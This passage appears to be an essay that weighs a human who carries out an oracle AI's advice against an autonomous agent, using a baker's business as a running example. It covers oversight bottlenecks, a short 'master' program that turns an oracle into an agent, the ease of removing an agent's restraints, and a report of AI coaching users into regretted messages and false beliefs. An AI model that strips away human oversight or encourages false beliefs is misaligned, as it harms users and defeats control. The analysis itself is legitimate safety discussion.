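People who trust the loop can reply that the baker sees the results and can stop whenever she likes. Fall did stop, and he had risked $100. The reply works well for mistakes that show up quickly and cost little, such as a discount that drives customers away.

It works only if she sees the trouble in time to act before the damage is permanent. With the mill, the damage becomes permanent when she signs in December, and she may not see it until a payment is late two years afterwards. Even instant feedback can come too late. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that the AI wrote or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately but couldn't unsend the message.

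In other cases the person sees the results and doesn't recognise the problem. Most of the people who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had encouraged still held those beliefs when the conversation ended. The baker could be in the same position if the oracle had recommended the ledger that hides unpaid bills, since the profits it showed would give her good reason to carry on.

Stopping also gets harder the longer she waits. With one shop, she loses perhaps a week working out what to do by herself. With twenty, she has leases and loans that assume further growth, and managers who expect instructions every morning. She may no longer know why the prices are what they are, because she stopped asking years ago. She could decide at the start always to consult a solicitor before certain steps, such as giving guarantees or transferring ownership. This would protect her even after she had stopped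 checking all other advice, as long as she still read the answers closely enough to recognise those steps.

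## What is lost in speed, skill and scale when a person carries out the steps

Even a baker who follows every answer exactly needs time to read it, act on it and report back. If each such step takes her five minutes and she works eight hours a day, she completes $8 \times 60/5 = 96$ steps a day. Software that takes five seconds a step and runs 24 hours a day completes $86{,}400/5 = 17{,}280$, or 180 times as many. The quicker steps account for a factor of 60 and the longer hours for a factor of three.

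A faster oracle would hardly help her. If she spends five of her 300 seconds waiting for its answer, an instant answer would save less than 2 per cent of her time. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen makes this point with Amdahl's law from computing. If a person accounts for a share $f$ of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/f$ times as fast. In his example, a human overseer takes up half the time between a trading program's decisions, so better software could make the process at most twice as fast. A competitor without an overseer has no such limit.

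The gap shrinks when the baker and the software both have to wait for other people, or for an oven. If the world takes $w$ seconds to respond to each step, then during working hours the loop takes

$$\frac{w+300}{w+5}$$

times as long as the software.

| Time the world takes to respond | Loop's time per step, as a multiple of the software's |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| One minute | 5.5 |
| One hour | 1.08 |
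| One day | 1.003 |

Most of the work of opening forty shops belongs near the bottom of this table. A landlord who needs a week to consider an offer will take that long whether a person or software sent it. At 96 steps a day, the baker's 3,650 questions would take up only 38 working days out of the ten years. Software could get through them in about five hours, but it would still have to wait for builders, banks and the apprentice who needs a year to become a manager.

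### When success depends on many attempts

The comparison is very different for a goal that takes many quick attempts. Suppose the baker wants an online advertisement that brings in customers, one wording in a thousand works, and she sees the result of each attempt at once. On average she needs 1,000 attempts, which take her ten working days and the software 83 minutes. If only one wording in a million works, she needs more than 28 years without a day off, while one copy of the software needs 58 days and a hundred copies running in parallel need about 14 hours.

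An AI system's ability to be copied is harder for a person to match. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system can be duplicated along with everything in its memory, and that the copies can share what they learn at high speed. They add that observing someone else's experience isn't always enough to learn how to make decisions. The baker would have to hire and train 180 people to keep up with one program, and 18,000 to keep up with a hundred copies.

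She can get around this by asking the oracle to write a program that tests the advertisements and then starting it herself, so that one turn of the loop covers a million attempts. If the program works through a fixed list, it is an ordinary tool. If it queries the oracle after each result to choose what to try next, it is the "master" program that Tallinn described, and she has launched an autonomous agent with no person between the steps.

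### Whether an agent also gives better answers

Branwen thinks speed is the less important of two arguments for agents. He mainly argues that a system that can act also becomes more intelligent, because it can choose what to compute, what to learn from and which experiments to run. A network can spend longer on the hard parts of a question. During training, it can pick the examples it would learn most from and request new data on subjects it has learned little about. He gives AlphaGo as an example. It became as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it reached positions that no human game had contained.

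Experienced people avoid the worst mistakes, so records of human behaviour rarely show what those mistakes lead to. An oracle trained only on records of successful bakers may have very little information about what happens after a baker misses a tax payment.

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can choose to only answer questions, which makes it a tool. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares the best possible systems of each kind, so a particular agent can still be worse than a particular tool. It also compares the agent with a tool alone, whereas the loop includes a person who can act.

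That person can run experiments for the oracle. Suppose the baker wants to know the temperature at which a new loaf starts to burn, and it lies within a range of 100 degrees. If she tried temperatures at random, she might need about a hundred bakes to find it to within a degree. If each bake cuts the remaining range in half, seven are enough, since $2^7 = 128$. The oracle can choose the temperature for each bake, and she can do the baking. Each loaf takes forty minutes in the oven, so her five minutes make little difference.

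However, a strictly myopic oracle might not suggest those bakes, because the first one is useful only for improving later answers, and training never rewards the oracle for that. The baker can avoid this problem by asking which test would be most informative, or the oracle's trainers can use an overseer who gives credit for useful tests. Otherwise, the loop leaves out some experiments that an agent would have run, even if the baker has time for them.

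A myopically trained oracle can still reason at length within a single answer. Branwen's argument therefore counts most strongly against an oracle that never learns from the results of its own advice, which is what consequence-invariant training is designed to produce.

### Using the oracle to build a better oracle

*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, by the researcher Steven Byrnes, replied that an oracle which isn't good enough can help people build a better one. They ask it how to improve its design, make the changes themselves and put the next question to the improved version. They could also ask it how to design a safe agent. Byrnes assumed that someone had already solved the technical problem of making a safe and honest oracle. He offered the argument with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note that the post was old, had some errors and did not reflect his current thinking.

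His reply answers Branwen's point about intelligence better than the one about speed. A better oracle may reduce the number of attempts the baker needs, though it doesn't make her read faster. If it could narrow a thousand advertisements down to ten, she would finish within an hour, while software working through all thousand was still running. This advantage depends on how far good reasoning can replace trials. It can replace many of them in chess, but in advertising or medicine somebody usually has to try things and see what works.

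Branwen expects people to abandon tools because agents will earn them more. Byrnes accepted that there will always be an incentive to try something more powerful and less safe, but he pointed out that cautious agents will lose to reckless ones for the same reason. Society has to agree to stop at some point, and he thought it would be easier to stop at oracles. "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" is a simple rule (AGIs are AIs of roughly human ability across most tasks), and outside auditors might be able to check it. Nobody could draw such a clear line between an agent that is cautious enough and one that isn't. A rogue employee could also remove an agent's restraints fairly easily, whereas turning an oracle into an agent might take more work.

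The "master" program that turns an oracle into an agent could be short, and Byrnes conceded that the barrier was probably not very high and would depend on how people built the oracle and controlled access to it. One reader objected that having a person technically in the loop may make little practical difference, and that leaving people out can be an advantage because it allows faster reactions. Another expected an unrestricted agent always to outperform an oracle and a human working together. Byrnes's case for banning agents can survive both objections, since a ban is only necessary if agents have an advantage. But it doesn't support the claim that an oracle and a human together are as powerful as an agent.

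### Good advice in inexperienced hands

An oracle's correct answer may still fail because the person lacks the skill to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The participants worked on practical tasks without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

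Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

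They then pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they devised after seeing the data, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with the models than without them. The models may well have helped somewhat, but they didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers.

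The participants averaged 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes, half the pace assumed for the baker. About 40 per cent of those who had the models never sent them a picture of their work. On one task the models often gave wrong details, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice such mistakes or ask the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it. The baker would have similar trouble if the oracle told her to knead until the dough "feels right".

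The trial doesn't show that an autonomous agent would have done better. An agent would have needed a robot with the same manual skills, and nobody tested one. The trial also used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only for about the last two weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. Better models could give more accurate instructions and ask for a photograph when one is needed. An experienced technician might also have got much more out of the same advice, so the loss depends partly on who carries it out.

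### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

Agents have the clearest advantage in software projects, because the work isn't physical and a computer can check much of it immediately. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. He estimated that translating its 535,496 lines of code would take a small team of engineers a full year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral source.

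Sumner ran about 50 automated procedures over 11 days. In the main one, a copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for mistakes and another corrected them. Up to 64 copies worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full translation took about two days. Nothing worked yet, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped the code from compiling. By July, Willison (2026) had found signs of the new version inside Anthropic's coding program, which suggests it was running on millions of devices.

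With a passive executor passing on every answer, the 1,448 files would have taken 5,792 answers, because each file needed a translation, two reviews and a set of corrections. At 96 answers a day, that is 60 working days, and compiling errors would add another 17 if each took one more answer. The loop would have needed about 15 weeks for work that the agents did in two and a half days, though it would still have been much quicker than Sumner's estimate for a team of engineers.

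Sumner still directed the work, supplying the goal, the method and much of the judgement, but he no longer carried out the steps himself. He spent about three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude before it wrote any code, tried the procedure on three files first, and then watched the output for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the first full run, some copies of Claude began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, and he had the instructions changed. He could also rely on an existing set of tests with a million separate checks.

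### How far agents get without help

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could manage tasks of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, passes on a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6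 months.

A week of programming differs from a week of running a bakery. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways in which METR says its original tasks differed from real work. A computer could score all of them, none involved other agents, and few penalised mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. The baker deals with rival shops, has little cash and can't take back a signature. The November update included some tasks that called for more judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

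Records from inside AI companies are messier and show agents doing less well. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents' success rate without help had risen between March and October from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of that length, and from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

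Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such records that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate how long a task an agent can complete in real work. He is probably right about the size of the gap today. But the gap doesn't mean a person should carry out every step, because intervening occasionally takes far less time. If an agent needs five minutes of attention every two hours, one person can look after 24 agents. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers were already running 5.7 working days of agent time per person per day in October.

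Running a hundred times as many experiments doesn't guarantee success either, and it achieves little if the ideas behind them are poor. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Each of six models could spend up to $10,000 per run looking for further improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1 per cent, so the agents were cheaper only on small budgets, up to $3,300 at best.

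### Goals that suit the loop and goals that don't

An oracle and a human together perform almost as well as an agent when a goal needs few steps and other people or physical processes limit the speed. They may do better when the work needs manual skill or a judgement that no computer can check. They do worse when results come back in seconds, when the same work has to happen in many places, or when the opponent is software.

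| Goal | What sets the pace | The loop compared with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lease a second shop | The landlord and the bank | About equal |
| Develop a new loaf | The oven and the baker's skill | Equal or better, unless the agent has a capable robot |
| Translate a large program | The number of answers | Months against days |
| Find one advertisement in a million | The number of attempts | Decades against days or hours |
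| Stop a theft by software | The thief | Usually too slow |

A single goal can also move down the table as the person makes progress towards it. With one shop, the baker can set her prices over breakfast. With forty shops selling 200 products each, she has 8,000 prices to set, and asking the oracle about them one at a time would take her 83 working days. She could let her managers set them, use one price list everywhere, or let software change the prices by itself. If a rival already uses such software to adjust its prices every hour, she may have to do the same to keep the forty shops that the loop helped her open.
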